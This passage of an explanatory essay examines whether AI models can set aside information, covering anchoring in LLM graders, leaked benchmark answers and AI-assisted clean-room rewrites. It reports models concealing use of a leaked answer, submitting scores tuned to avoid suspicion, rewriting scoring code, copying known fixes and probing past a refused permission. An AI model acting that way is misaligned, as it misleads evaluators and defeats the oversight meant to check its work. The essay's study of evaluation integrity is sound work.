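The warning did not reduce the total effect of the history, but it changed how the history affected the score. Without the warning, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each additional point in the earlier score, while with it, earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 led to almost the same result. GPT-4.1 seems to have stopped using the earlier score but still marked the text down for having a history of rejection. The experiment can't show which part of that history was responsible, because the revision label, attempt number and earlier score all appeared together.

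The warning also made GPT-4.1 give higher scores when there was no history to disregard. Its score with both the warning and the history (4.04) was therefore only 0.20 below its score with neither (4.25). The warning had mostly raised scores in general, so comparing only these two scores would wrongly suggest that it had removed half of the history's effect.

The warning was more effective on data from the messaging company where the researchers work. GPT-4.1 had to sort customers' messages into three categories: compliant, drifting or prohibited. The researchers took 219 messages that an earlier model had classified correctly and added a randomly chosen wrong label to the prompt, presented as the earlier verdict. This lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. The margin of error was about five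 points, so the label may still have had a modest effect.

For another 222 messages, the prompt included a wrong label that the earlier model had actually given. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes when it didn't see the label and 11.3% when it did. With the warning, it corrected 29.7% without the label and 22.5% with it, so the gap shrank from about 10 points to 7. These labels were probably harder to disregard because they were more plausible. Without seeing the labels, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on 66% of these messages but chose the randomly assigned label on only 11% of the others.

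More reasoning does not reliably help models disregard information in the prompt. In the experiment with the summary, step-by-step analysis increased the effect of the history. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce anchoring in seven models. Asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five questions, but the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

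### A misleading tool description

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether models could ignore the wording of a tool's description. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, they rated their strain from 1 to 7. Szeider treats these ratings only as outputs, regardless of whether models have anything like feelings.

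One of the tools did nothing, but its description said it cleared accumulated strain and returned the system to a neutral state. After models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. Szeider then added an instruction saying that this language was cosmetic and that the ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding.

The instruction failed for two models. Grok 4's ratings fell by 1.12 points after it used the tool, compared with 1.38 without the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 2.41 points, compared with 1.52 without the instruction, though one unusual run inflates the 2.41 figure. Their ratings also fell by 0.57 and 0.30 points, respectively, after they used a tool with a neutral description, so the description accounts for only part of each drop. Mock jurors stopped using a recording when a judge gave them good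 reason to think it was worthless. Grok and Gemini had a similar reason to discount the description, but it still affected their ratings.

Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, never used the tool when given the instruction, though it had used it about thirty times in ten runs without the instruction. Its average rating was 3.53, close to the 3.65 it gave when it had the neutral tool instead. Opus therefore came close to the ratings it would have given without the misleading description, but because it avoided the tool, the result doesn't show whether it would have discounted the description if it had used the tool. GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely under the instruction for a reliable comparison.

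### Sympathy for a defendant

Models can also be unaffected by a factor that sways people. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A military commander had been convicted of helping others commit war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. The question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had directed his help specifically toward the crimes. Some judges received a precedent supporting the conviction, and the others received one supporting reversal.

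The experiment also varied the defendant's character. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while Borislav Vuković publicly ridiculed the tribunal. When the precedent supported the conviction, the human judges upheld it every time for Vuković but only about 40% of the time for Horvat. GPT-4o decided each version 25 times and upheld the conviction 24 times for Vuković and 25 times for Horvat. Across the whole experiment, the precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions and the defendant's character did not. The size of the character effect among human judges is uncertain because there were so few of them in each group.

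This is good evidence that sympathy had little influence on GPT-4o, but not that GPT-4o can disregard sympathy when instructed to, because the prompt contained no such instruction. Even when Posner and Saran told it to take sympathy into account, its decisions did not depend on the defendant's character. Upholding or reversing a conviction is also a crude measure, because a slight influence might not change a nearly unanimous decision but would probably show up in a score from 0 to 5.

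Whether the defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers also depended on the role the prompt gave it. When asked to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it agreed significantly more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of what the human judges had done.

Newer models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran tested four models with the full case documents, each at two levels of randomness, and sympathy had an effect in four of the eight tests. Llama 4 Scout favored the sympathetic defendant at both levels and GPT-4.1 favored him at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either level.

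Differences between the models are a better explanation for GPT-4o's behavior than the one Posner and Saran suggest, which is that it may have missed the subtle signs of character because it received summaries of the longest documents. Those summaries covered only the precedent and the trial judgment. The passages about the defendant's character were in the briefs and the statement of facts, which GPT-4o received in full. When prompted to consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's work on reconciliation in some of its explanations. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner says the AI "simply followed the law", which describes GPT-4o better than it describes some of its successors.

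### Inadmissible evidence and supplied answers

Few studies have repeated the jury experiments by telling models to disregard a confession or an old conviction. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had twenty models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, but all the evidence was admissible and Wu told the models to consider everything. Wu gave each juror a background and political views, and the jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose backgrounds differed from their own. A model playing a biased person may be following the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could set the bias aside.

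Experiments with supplied answers often leave out the instruction too. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), some prompts contained a mathematics problem, its answer marked as restricted data, and a note reminding a research assistant to remove the answer line before prompting the model. The note implied that the model was not supposed to see the answer, but the prompt did not tell the model to solve the problem without it. A model that copied the answer may have misjudged what the user wanted rather than failed to disregard the answer.

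*Unable to Forget* (2025) tests an explicit instruction more directly. Models read a long series of updates to the values of the same items and had to report the latest value of each. Earlier values interfered with their answers. Telling the models to disregard all previous values of an item made little difference for most of them, especially after many updates, and made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. Since the old values were of no use for the task, this looks more like inability than unwillingness, although a different prompt might still have worked.

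Zhang's role-playing scenes also provide direct evidence of success. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned at greater length, it almost stopped using information from speech that its character could not understand. The task clearly separated what the character knew from what it didn't, whereas a grader has no such boundary between a text's real quality and the impression left by its earlier score.

### What is easiest to disregard

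Models seem to disregard information most easily when they have good independent grounds for an answer. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites evidence that models grading answers often ignore a reference answer if it is wrong. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B a possible anchor before asking it to estimate a quantity. On general-knowledge questions, the model typically gave the answer it already knew, and the anchor had no effect. On questions about invented quantities, its estimates were close to the anchor. Using the only available clue may be sensible in that case, but a model told to ignore it would have nothing else on which to base an estimate.

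Tasks with few possible outputs also tend to leak less than open-ended ones. This partly explains the difference between Holtzman and West's short jokes and their stories, and may help explain why Kapetanovic and colleagues' warning worked better for choosing among three labels than for scoring a summary. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found larger shifts when models compared creative writing than when they compared factual explanations. But the subject of the text is not the only factor, since a grade is partly a matter of opinion even when the text is about facts. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' main experiment, an earlier score lowered grades by an average of 0.34 points for answers to factual questions and 0.28 for creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews.

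The kind of information matters too. *The Judge Who Never Admits* reports that irrelevant details about a text's source or date could change a model's verdict, while details about ethnicity had almost no effect. This may be because developers have tried for years to reduce ethnic bias. Information is probably harder to disregard when it is plausible, as the two sets of customer messages suggest, or when it appears to come from an expert.

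False information in a prompt can sway a model even when the model can check the answer itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a model judging whether another system had moved a database correctly. The model confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but it had also been given a note in which a supposed expert falsely reported a problem. It failed the work with a score of 0.70, compared with the 0.99 it gave the same work without the note.

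## What do models do when they come across the answers to a test?

In most experiments with prompts, researchers chose the information that a model had to disregard. When a model comes across the answers to a test of its abilities, it is usually by accident, and the people running the test may not find out until afterward.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. A benchmark works only if its problems are held out, meaning the model has not seen them before. Otherwise a high score may reflect memory instead of skill.

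Answers get into training data because developers collect much of it from the web, where people publish and discuss benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions correctly without search tools or extended reasoning. It deduced the answer in some long responses, so Anthropic considers its 15.1% accuracy among short responses a better upper limit on memorization.

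A model can also find answers while it works. Many models now act as agents, which run commands, open files and search the web. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), an agent can retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a medical benchmark.

Models are especially likely to come across the answers to coding tests. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, most tasks are real bugs that programmers have since fixed in public projects. The agent receives the project as it was before the fix and has to repair the bug, and hidden tests then check the repair. But the original fix is still online, and the project's files may include a history of changes made after the date of the bug. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes official SWE-bench files that still contained these later changes because of an error.

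Developers can filter training data, and evaluators can delete files or block websites before a test begins. But some tests require web access, so evaluators can't block every source. Once the model has read the answer, the only safeguard left during the run is an instruction not to use it, which works only if the model complies.

### An answer found by accident

An early version of Mythos Preview was working on an estimation task for someone at Anthropic and had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer, 0.917, appeared in the results. The model didn't report this. It submitted the leaked value with a confidence interval (a range meant to show how uncertain the estimate is), which it deliberately widened so that the range would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

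The card's introduction gives a different account of what seems to be the same episode. There, the model tries to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer, while making sure its submission isn't too accurate. In both accounts, the model hides what happened.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, using tools that link it to concepts or translate it into words. They found no sign of wrongdoing when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it came across the answer by accident. Activity associated with cheating appeared once the model had seen the answer, and one translation read "I cannot undo seeing this information". These translations are approximate, but the model's written reasoning about what would look plausible is clear without them.

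Once the model had seen 0.917, it could not have met the non-use standard by continuing without disclosing this. Submitting the number uses it. Solving the problem again is better, but the answer can still affect which results the model checks. The model has a reason to look for a mistake if its first method gives 0.85, and to stop if it gives 0.91. A model that had never seen the answer would treat both results alike. Deliberately submitting a wrong number is overcorrection. If the model gives up without explanation, the evaluator records a failure on a problem the model might have solved.

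Disclosure doesn't strictly meet the standard either, because an ignorant model would have nothing to disclose. But it tells the evaluator that the result is compromised, so someone else can decide what to do with it. Some of the judges in Wistrich and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they offered to withdraw from the case. The widened interval hid the problem by making the leaked answer look like an honest estimate from a slightly unsure model.

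Such cases were very rare. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and none for the final version. But in most of those sessions, the model probably had nothing to cover up. If a model came across a forbidden answer once in 100,000 sessions and covered it up in a tenth of those sessions, the overall rate would be one in a million. The published rates therefore don't show how a model usually behaves after seeing an answer.

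### A worse score to avoid suspicion

In another run, Mythos Preview chose how much of its advantage to reveal. Its task was to train a forecasting program on one set of data and submit predictions for another. It gained access to the true values it was supposed to predict and trained on them. It then compared possible submissions by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predictions and the true values, where lower is better.

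The model thought that one version, with an error close to zero, would look suspicious if anyone checked. It judged that another, with an error of 3.71, would clearly pass. It submitted a third, with an error of 0.89. The lower error didn't improve its score, which depended only on whether the submission passed.

Anthropic says that the model's stated aim was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to appear less capable. A comment in the test's code complicates the case, because it described this kind of cheating as an interesting capability to observe, and the model cited it as possible permission. Still, a model confident that it had permission would have had little reason to worry about looking suspicious. Anthropic's monitoring found no clear cover-ups by the final version of Mythos Preview, but this run came from that version.

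Researchers found the run by having another model screen 1,000 test transcripts for deliberate underperformance and other concerning behavior, then reading the twenty it rated most suspicious. In four of the twenty, Mythos Preview found an unfair way to do well but rejected it on ethical grounds, sometimes scoring zero as a result. In two others, it also considered the ethics but submitted the unfair result. In two more, it changed the scoring system to always give perfect marks.

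So the model could leave an advantage unused. But these numbers don't show how often it did, because a screen for underperformance is more likely to catch runs where the model gave up a high score than runs where it took one. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the model reported the opportunity in those four runs. Stopping prevents one unfair result, but reporting the flaw would let evaluators fix it for every later run.

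### How often agents look up the answers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old test transcripts for cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, CAISI found three instances of GPT-5 using an online solution to solve a challenge and one of o3 doing so. It found none among the other models it checked.

Later coding agents did it far more often. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, had a model examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of the benchmark. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful runs retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Most found it on the public web, and others in the project's later history.

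When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus's score fell less than one might expect from the 63%. Runs that retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 percentage points of the original 87.1%, and other successful runs for about 32. If the model could still solve those other tasks after the change, it also solved roughly three quarters of the tasks on which it had previously looked up the fix, which means it had often copied answers to problems it could solve.

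Jain also compared models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

| Model, at its highest tested setting | Standard test | With history removed and internet restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |

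Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by about 15 points in the standard test but by only 6 in the restricted one. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate help, so copied fixes may not explain all of the difference. The gap between a model's standard and restricted scores grew with each version of Opus but did not grow from one GPT model to the other.

The UK AI Security Institute likewise found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The Decoder gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. These figures also include guessing and attacks on the test's infrastructure, so the rates for looking up answers must be lower. The institute attributes the differences largely to how developers train each model.

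Training can teach a model to look for answers. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, and a copied fix passes the tests as well as an original one. Researchers at the AI company Poolside noticed this when a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend of training, to about 64%, with no similar improvement elsewhere. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, explains that the model had been finding fixes in the projects' later history. After the researchers removed that history, agents looked on the code-sharing site GitHub, then in web archives and older releases of the software. *Maco-RL* (November 2026) reports similar behavior in training and testing, including models that copied the missing code from duplicates elsewhere in the project.

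### Does telling them not to help?

A model that looks up a fix isn't necessarily disobeying instructions. Many coding tests don't forbid it, and programmers look things up all the time. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that had to write an image-rendering program, found a similar program on the website of that program's author, and used it as inspiration. They did not think this was clearly cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is part of a programmer's job.

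NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, argues that a test's validity depends more on the evaluator's intent than on the model's. If a test is meant to measure debugging, a copied fix spoils the result even if the model had no reason to think copying was wrong. But only runs with an explicit instruction can show whether a model complies with one.

Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-bench Pro prompts telling the model not to cheat by using online solutions or copying from the project's history. In early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to cheating, cheating fell measurably but didn't stop, though they give no figures. They also report that the team behind Harbor, a system for running agent tests, saw cheating drop drastically on another benchmark after adding a similar warning.

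During training, Anthropic's Mythos Preview sometimes got around restrictions on what it could access, including by recovering information deliberately hidden as part of the task. An automated review flagged the model for getting around access restrictions in about 0.2% of training episodes, and prompts telling it not to were "not always effective".

The clearest figures come from a related test, in which models are given coding tasks that are impossible to complete as specified. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of these tasks without a warning and 20.0% with one, according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card. But Jain found that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

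When these warnings work, they mostly do so by keeping models from looking for the answer, so a drop in cheating doesn't show that models can ignore an answer they have already read. In the database case, the instruction prohibited reading the records, and the model's serious failure came after it had read one by accident. A better instruction would also specify what the model should do after an accidental read, for example stop, report what it saw and not submit an estimate.

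### What evaluators do with affected results

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 tasks, looks up the answers to 40 of them and gets those right. It solves 48 of the other 60 by itself. The evaluator can report very different scores depending on how they count the 40 answers the model looked up.

| Treatment of the 40 tasks | Score | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 88% | Finding existing answers is part of the skill being tested |
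| Discard them | 80% | They were about as hard for the model as the other 60 |
| Count them as failures | 48% | The model could not have solved any of them by itself |
| Run them again without the answers, and the model solves 24 | 72% | Removing the answers takes away nothing else it needs |

Discarding runs in which a model finds the answers is reasonable if the answers turn up at random. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic excluded runs with problems such as cheating and had people check all the top-scoring runs. But if a model looks for answers mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs leaves the easier tasks and makes the model seem more capable than it is.

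Counting affected runs as failures avoids rewarding the model, but may understate its ability. This choice greatly affected the time horizon that METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one run, the model extracted hidden code with information about the expected answer, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

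The Decoder reported that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, but that other ways of treating cheating gave estimates as high as more than 270 hours. METR published the range but did not consider any of the figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. Reporting several scores is honest, but readers can't conclude much about what the model can do from a range this wide.

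Running the tasks again without the leaks gives more information than marking them wrong. When Anthropic tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, it found eleven problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran the problems, and eight answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, whereas marking all eleven wrong would have lowered it by nearly a full percentage point. Anthropic found three more cases in a single agent's results and marked them wrong without rerunning them. If those problems were similar, the agent could probably have solved some of them without the leak.

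Evaluators can also remove the answers before the first run. Epoch AI says on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it blocks network access and deletes each project's later history. This makes the benchmark a better test of debugging, but it doesn't show how well an agent would use the web and a project's records in an ordinary job.

None of this removes answers from a model's weights. In one SWE-bench task, Mythos Preview developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the original fix and reproduced its helper functions exactly. Anthropic had another model estimate how likely each solution was to have come from memory, based on signs such as identical comments. At the main threshold, filtering out problems with suspicious solutions removed 8–15% of each benchmark and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. This result depends on memorized solutions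 looking like the originals, so a model that remembered the idea behind a fix but wrote different code could pass the filter.

Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, were in Mythos Preview's training data. Anthropic changed 100 questions or their images so that the correct answers were different but the difficulty was about the same. Mythos Preview did better on the new versions than on the originals, which is good evidence that memory contributed little to its score. Another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, uses images from exams and textbooks, many of which were also in the training data. Anthropic could not make enough comparable changes to it, so it left that score out of the model's system card.

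## Can AI do a clean-room rewrite of software it was trained on?

A language model trained on a program's source code has already been exposed to what a clean-room team is not supposed to see. A company can start the model in an empty folder, cut off its internet access and show it only a specification, but these precautions don't remove what it learned in training. The Sedona Conference makes it a condition of using AI tools in a clean room that their training left out the protected information. That condition is hard to meet for popular open-source programs, because models learn programming largely from public code.

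### The chardet rewrite

Chardet is a Python library that works out which character encoding a text uses, since the same bytes can stand for different letters in different encodings. Mark Pilgrim translated it from Mozilla's code and released it in 2006. Its license, the LGPL, lets anyone use and change the code but requires modified versions to keep the same license.

Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted to drop that requirement because it kept chardet out of Python's standard library. The old design had also become slow. Blanchard explains in *chardet rewrite controversy* that he had Claude rewrite chardet in five days, starting on February 25, 2026. He wanted to keep the name and the commands other programs use to call it, but to base nothing on code under the LGPL or the related GPL. He told Claude not to look at chardet's existing code and started it in an empty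 code repository.

Blanchard doesn't claim his rewrite was done in a real clean room. He wrote the specification after more than a decade of work on the old code, and Claude, which wrote the program, had been trained on that code.

According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, version 7.0.0 came out on March 2 under the MIT License, which lets people reuse code even in closed products. Pilgrim, who had left the public internet in 2011, objected two days later. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) quotes his complaint that the maintainers had no right to change the license. He considered their claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant because they had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code", and he said that using a "fancy code generator" didn't give them any more rights.

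Blanchard replied that the rewrite had lacked the separation a clean room requires. But he called a clean room "a means to an end", a way to ensure that new code does not derive from old code, and said he could show that independence by measuring the result.

### What Claude read and what it remembered

Blanchard's published transcripts of the rewrite show that his instruction alone did not stop Claude from trying to access the old code. On the first day, a subagent (a copy of the model that handles part of a job) tried to list the old repository's files. When Blanchard refused permission, it tried to list the folder above instead. Claude stopped searching this way only after he moved the new repository away from the old one.

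Blanchard also told Claude to read three old files for data such as which languages use which encodings. He had written two of them himself and nearly all of the third.

The biggest exposure came two days later, when subagents read a 567-line file from the old version in full without being told to. They were checking how some old options behaved so that the new version could support them. Claude had already written the main detection code, so reading this file can't have influenced its first version. Blanchard adds that the project's history credits 510 of the lines to him, but it credits each line to whoever last changed it, which is weak evidence of who designed the file. He also acknowledges that parts of the design came from Mozilla.

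Controlling what Claude read during the rewrite could not affect what was already in its weights. To find out what it remembered, Blanchard had Claude describe chardet in as much detail as it could, without the source code or a web search. Claude explained how the program tracks which bytes may follow which in each encoding, and how it uses letter frequencies to choose between the encodings that remain. But Claude left out several components, got a formula wrong, and invented names for states that have only numbers in the real code.

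Blanchard takes these mistakes as evidence that a model can't reliably reconstruct exact code from its training. They suggest that Claude had not memorized every detail, but asking a model for a description is a poor test of what it reproduces when it writes code. And a programmer who remembers how a program works can use that knowledge without copying any of its code.

### How similar the new code is

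Blanchard compared versions of chardet using JPlag, a tool that universities run to detect plagiarism. JPlag ignores formatting and variable names, so changing them should not hide a copy.

| Versions compared | Average similarity | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08% | 99.11% |
| 2.3.0 and 3.0.0 | 36.51% | 44.49% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% |
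| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50% | 0.65% |

The maximum is more informative than the average, because version 6.0.0 kept the old detection code but added so much other material that the average fell to 3.30%. Between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, even the maximum is tiny. JPlag found only three matching passages, all routine: lists of imported components, the setup of a command-line tool, and two unrelated lists with the same punctuation. This is strong evidence that Claude did not copy chardet's text.

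A low similarity score is weaker evidence that the new program was not derived from the old one. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a Lisp translation of chardet would also score very low, though most people would say it derived from the original. A milder example in the table is version 3.0.0, which was less than 50% similar to the previous version even though it was plainly a continuation of the same program. By Blanchard's account, it standardized names, reported the language of a text as well as its encoding, and added support for Turkish.

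Blanchard also searched the project's history for surviving lines by Pilgrim and found none in version 7, but the search could have had the same result if someone else had translated Pilgrim's code line by line.

The program's design is better evidence. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors in parallel, each reading the text byte by byte and keeping a running score. The new one passes the text through twelve stages, each of which either settles the answer or narrows the candidates. A translation would normally have kept the old design.

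A second plagiarism tool found some overlap in substance, including a way of counting empty bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard says any programmer would arrive at these independently, which is a claim about what someone who had never seen chardet would have written. Encoding detectors from Firefox, Google and IBM give his claim some support, because they use the same general techniques as version 7. But IBM's drew on the same Mozilla research paper as the original chardet, so it is not fully independent.

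The scores would be easier to interpret if we knew how independently written Python detectors typically score against the old chardet. If they scored about 1%, version 7 would look ordinary. If they scored 5%, version 7 would look suspiciously different, perhaps because Claude had steered away from code it remembered. That would be overcorrection under the non-use standard, though a copyright owner would have no reason to complain.

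### A compiler written without the internet

A month before the chardet release, Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes a larger project. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. In two weeks, and for just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system's kernel. Carlini called this a "clean-room implementation", explaining that Claude had no internet access.

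In *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, Edwards (2026) called the clean-room description somewhat misleading. Claude's training data almost certainly included the source code of GCC and Clang, two widely used C compilers, and of many smaller ones.

The objection to the term "clean-room" is correct, but cutting off the internet did keep Claude from copying a compiler straight into its context, where verbatim reproduction is much more likely. The programmer antirez agreed with blocking the internet and other compilers' source code, but he would have given the agents more reference material, such as processor manuals and research on compiler design, which a clean room would allow.

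Carlini also used GCC as a reference. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel, he had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the bug involved the files Claude's compiler had handled. This relied on GCC's behavior rather than its source code, so it's compatible with a clean room.

Chris Lattner, who built Clang and the LLVM compiler tools behind it, looked for traces of earlier compilers in the published code and concluded that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust (Lattner 2026, *The Claude C Compiler*). One sign was an instruction named GetElementPtr, as in LLVM. A compiler needs some way to calculate memory addresses but doesn't need to use that name, so the name is good evidence that Claude drew on its knowledge of LLVM. Claude could have learned the name from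 a textbook, though, so it isn't evidence of copied code. Lattner also mentions reports of standard files and utility code that strongly resemble existing ones, which would be more serious.

As a further sign, a programmer who examined the project reported that Claude's compiler behaved like chibicc, a small compiler, in about thirty unusual cases. The programmer also said that the agents' working folder contained the source code of several compilers for testing. If so, some of the resemblance could have come from those files rather than from training, even without internet access.

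Lattner finds it ridiculous to criticize Claude for learning from earlier compilers, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang. That is a reasonable defense of the compiler, but it doesn't justify calling it "clean room", a term he doesn't apply to his own work either.

### When the source code isn't public

In October 2026, the developer Brandon Thomas released ArtCraft, a set of free replacements for seven Adobe programs, including Photoshop and Premiere. He made them with Claude Opus 5.5 and described them as clean-room reimplementations. This is supposed to mean that they rely on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's programs behave, without using Adobe's code (Guadamuz, 2026, *Recreating Adobe*). For example, the Photoshop replacement uses Adobe's published description of Photoshop's file format.

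The announcement attracted a lot of attention because Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 about two weeks earlier. Thomas soon said the programs were "not anywhere close to ready", and InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the project's own plan rated them 45% ready for real work.

Guadamuz notes that nobody outside the ArtCraft project knows how much of the code Claude wrote, how closely Thomas directed it, or whether the clean-room claim would survive scrutiny. Blanchard's transcripts let critics find every old file that Claude had opened, but without similar records, ArtCraft's claim depends on Thomas's word.

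Yet ArtCraft may have been in a better position than chardet to do a genuine clean-room rewrite. Adobe doesn't publish the source code of its current programs, so Claude was probably trained on very little of it. Claude would have learned a lot about Photoshop from manuals and tutorials, but these mostly explain what the program does, which others can generally imitate without infringing copyright.

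One objection to the chardet rewrite was that anyone could now strip the license from an open-source program in two steps. One model session would read the code and describe what it does, and a second would write a new version from that description. This follows the clean-room procedure, with two sessions replacing two teams. For a closed-source program, the procedure could work much as it does with people, provided someone checks that the description contains no protected material. For a famous open-source program, the second session starts with an empty context but has the same weights as the first, so it may have just as much knowledge of the original from training.

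Closed source code can still reach a model through its context. A program sold without its source code contains machine instructions, which models have become good at turning into a readable form. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) describes a tool called Reverse Engineer Anything, which lets an agent inspect an application, explain how a feature works and build a version of it for another project. Walled Culture calls this kind of work "clean room" reverse engineering, but a clean room separates the team that examines the original from the team that writes the replacement, and an agent that examines the machine code and then writes the replacement does both jobs. There is no public evidence that Thomas worked this way.

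Some users say Anthropic has begun to restrict such work. *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* (Tom's Hardware, October 31) reported that Claude was refusing some reverse-engineering tasks. Claude reportedly had an instruction to build original games but not to recreate a specific existing one. Such a rule restricts what the model produces, so it doesn't depend on the model's ability to set aside what it learned in training.

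### Does asking for independent code help?

Models sometimes reproduce code from memory, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to have done with a known fix in a coding test. Programmers who sued over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, gave examples in which it had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim", and claimed that this becomes more likely as models grow. People looking for copies chose these examples, so they don't show how often copying happens in ordinary use.

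Blanchard says research on memorization suggests that telling a model to avoid the original reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. His own project can't confirm this because Claude wrote only one version, with that instruction, and there is no version written without it for comparison. The new design, which Blanchard helped specify, could explain the low similarity by itself.

A proper test would have a model write the same program many times, with and without the instruction, then compare both sets with the original. It would also need versions written by people who had never seen the original, because even independently written versions will have some similarities to it. For very widely known code, it may be easier to find such people than a model that has never seen it.

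Such an instruction also assumes the model can recognize the code it is supposed to avoid. When Guadamuz asked Claude Opus 5.5 about its abilities, it answered that it can't always tell whether its code resembles something from its training. Models' statements about their own workings are often unreliable, but this one is at least a reason to check the code instead of asking the model whether it copied anything.

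### What copyright law asks

To prove that someone copied a program, its owner usually has to show that that person had access to it and that the two programs are substantially similar in what copyright protects. Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea, but not the idea. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) gives the example of *The Lion King*. The film is protected, but nobody can own the idea of lions loosely acting out *Hamlet*.

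A program's structure can count as expression too, so changing every line is not always enough. American courts often use a test from a 1992 case, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Break the original down into levels, from its overall purpose through its structure to individual lines.
2. At each level, remove what copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates.
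3. Compare what is left with the new program.

Blanchard argues that chardet has nothing left to compare after the second step. An empty-byte count is an obvious technique, and the equivalence between two encodings is a fact. Blanchard has an interest in that conclusion, but the third step would be difficult for Pilgrim because the designs differ and he would have to identify a protected part that survived.

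Someone who independently writes the same code as another programmer does not infringe copyright, so access to the original code matters a great deal when two programs are alike. If the programs share no protected expression, proof of access doesn't help the copyright owner.

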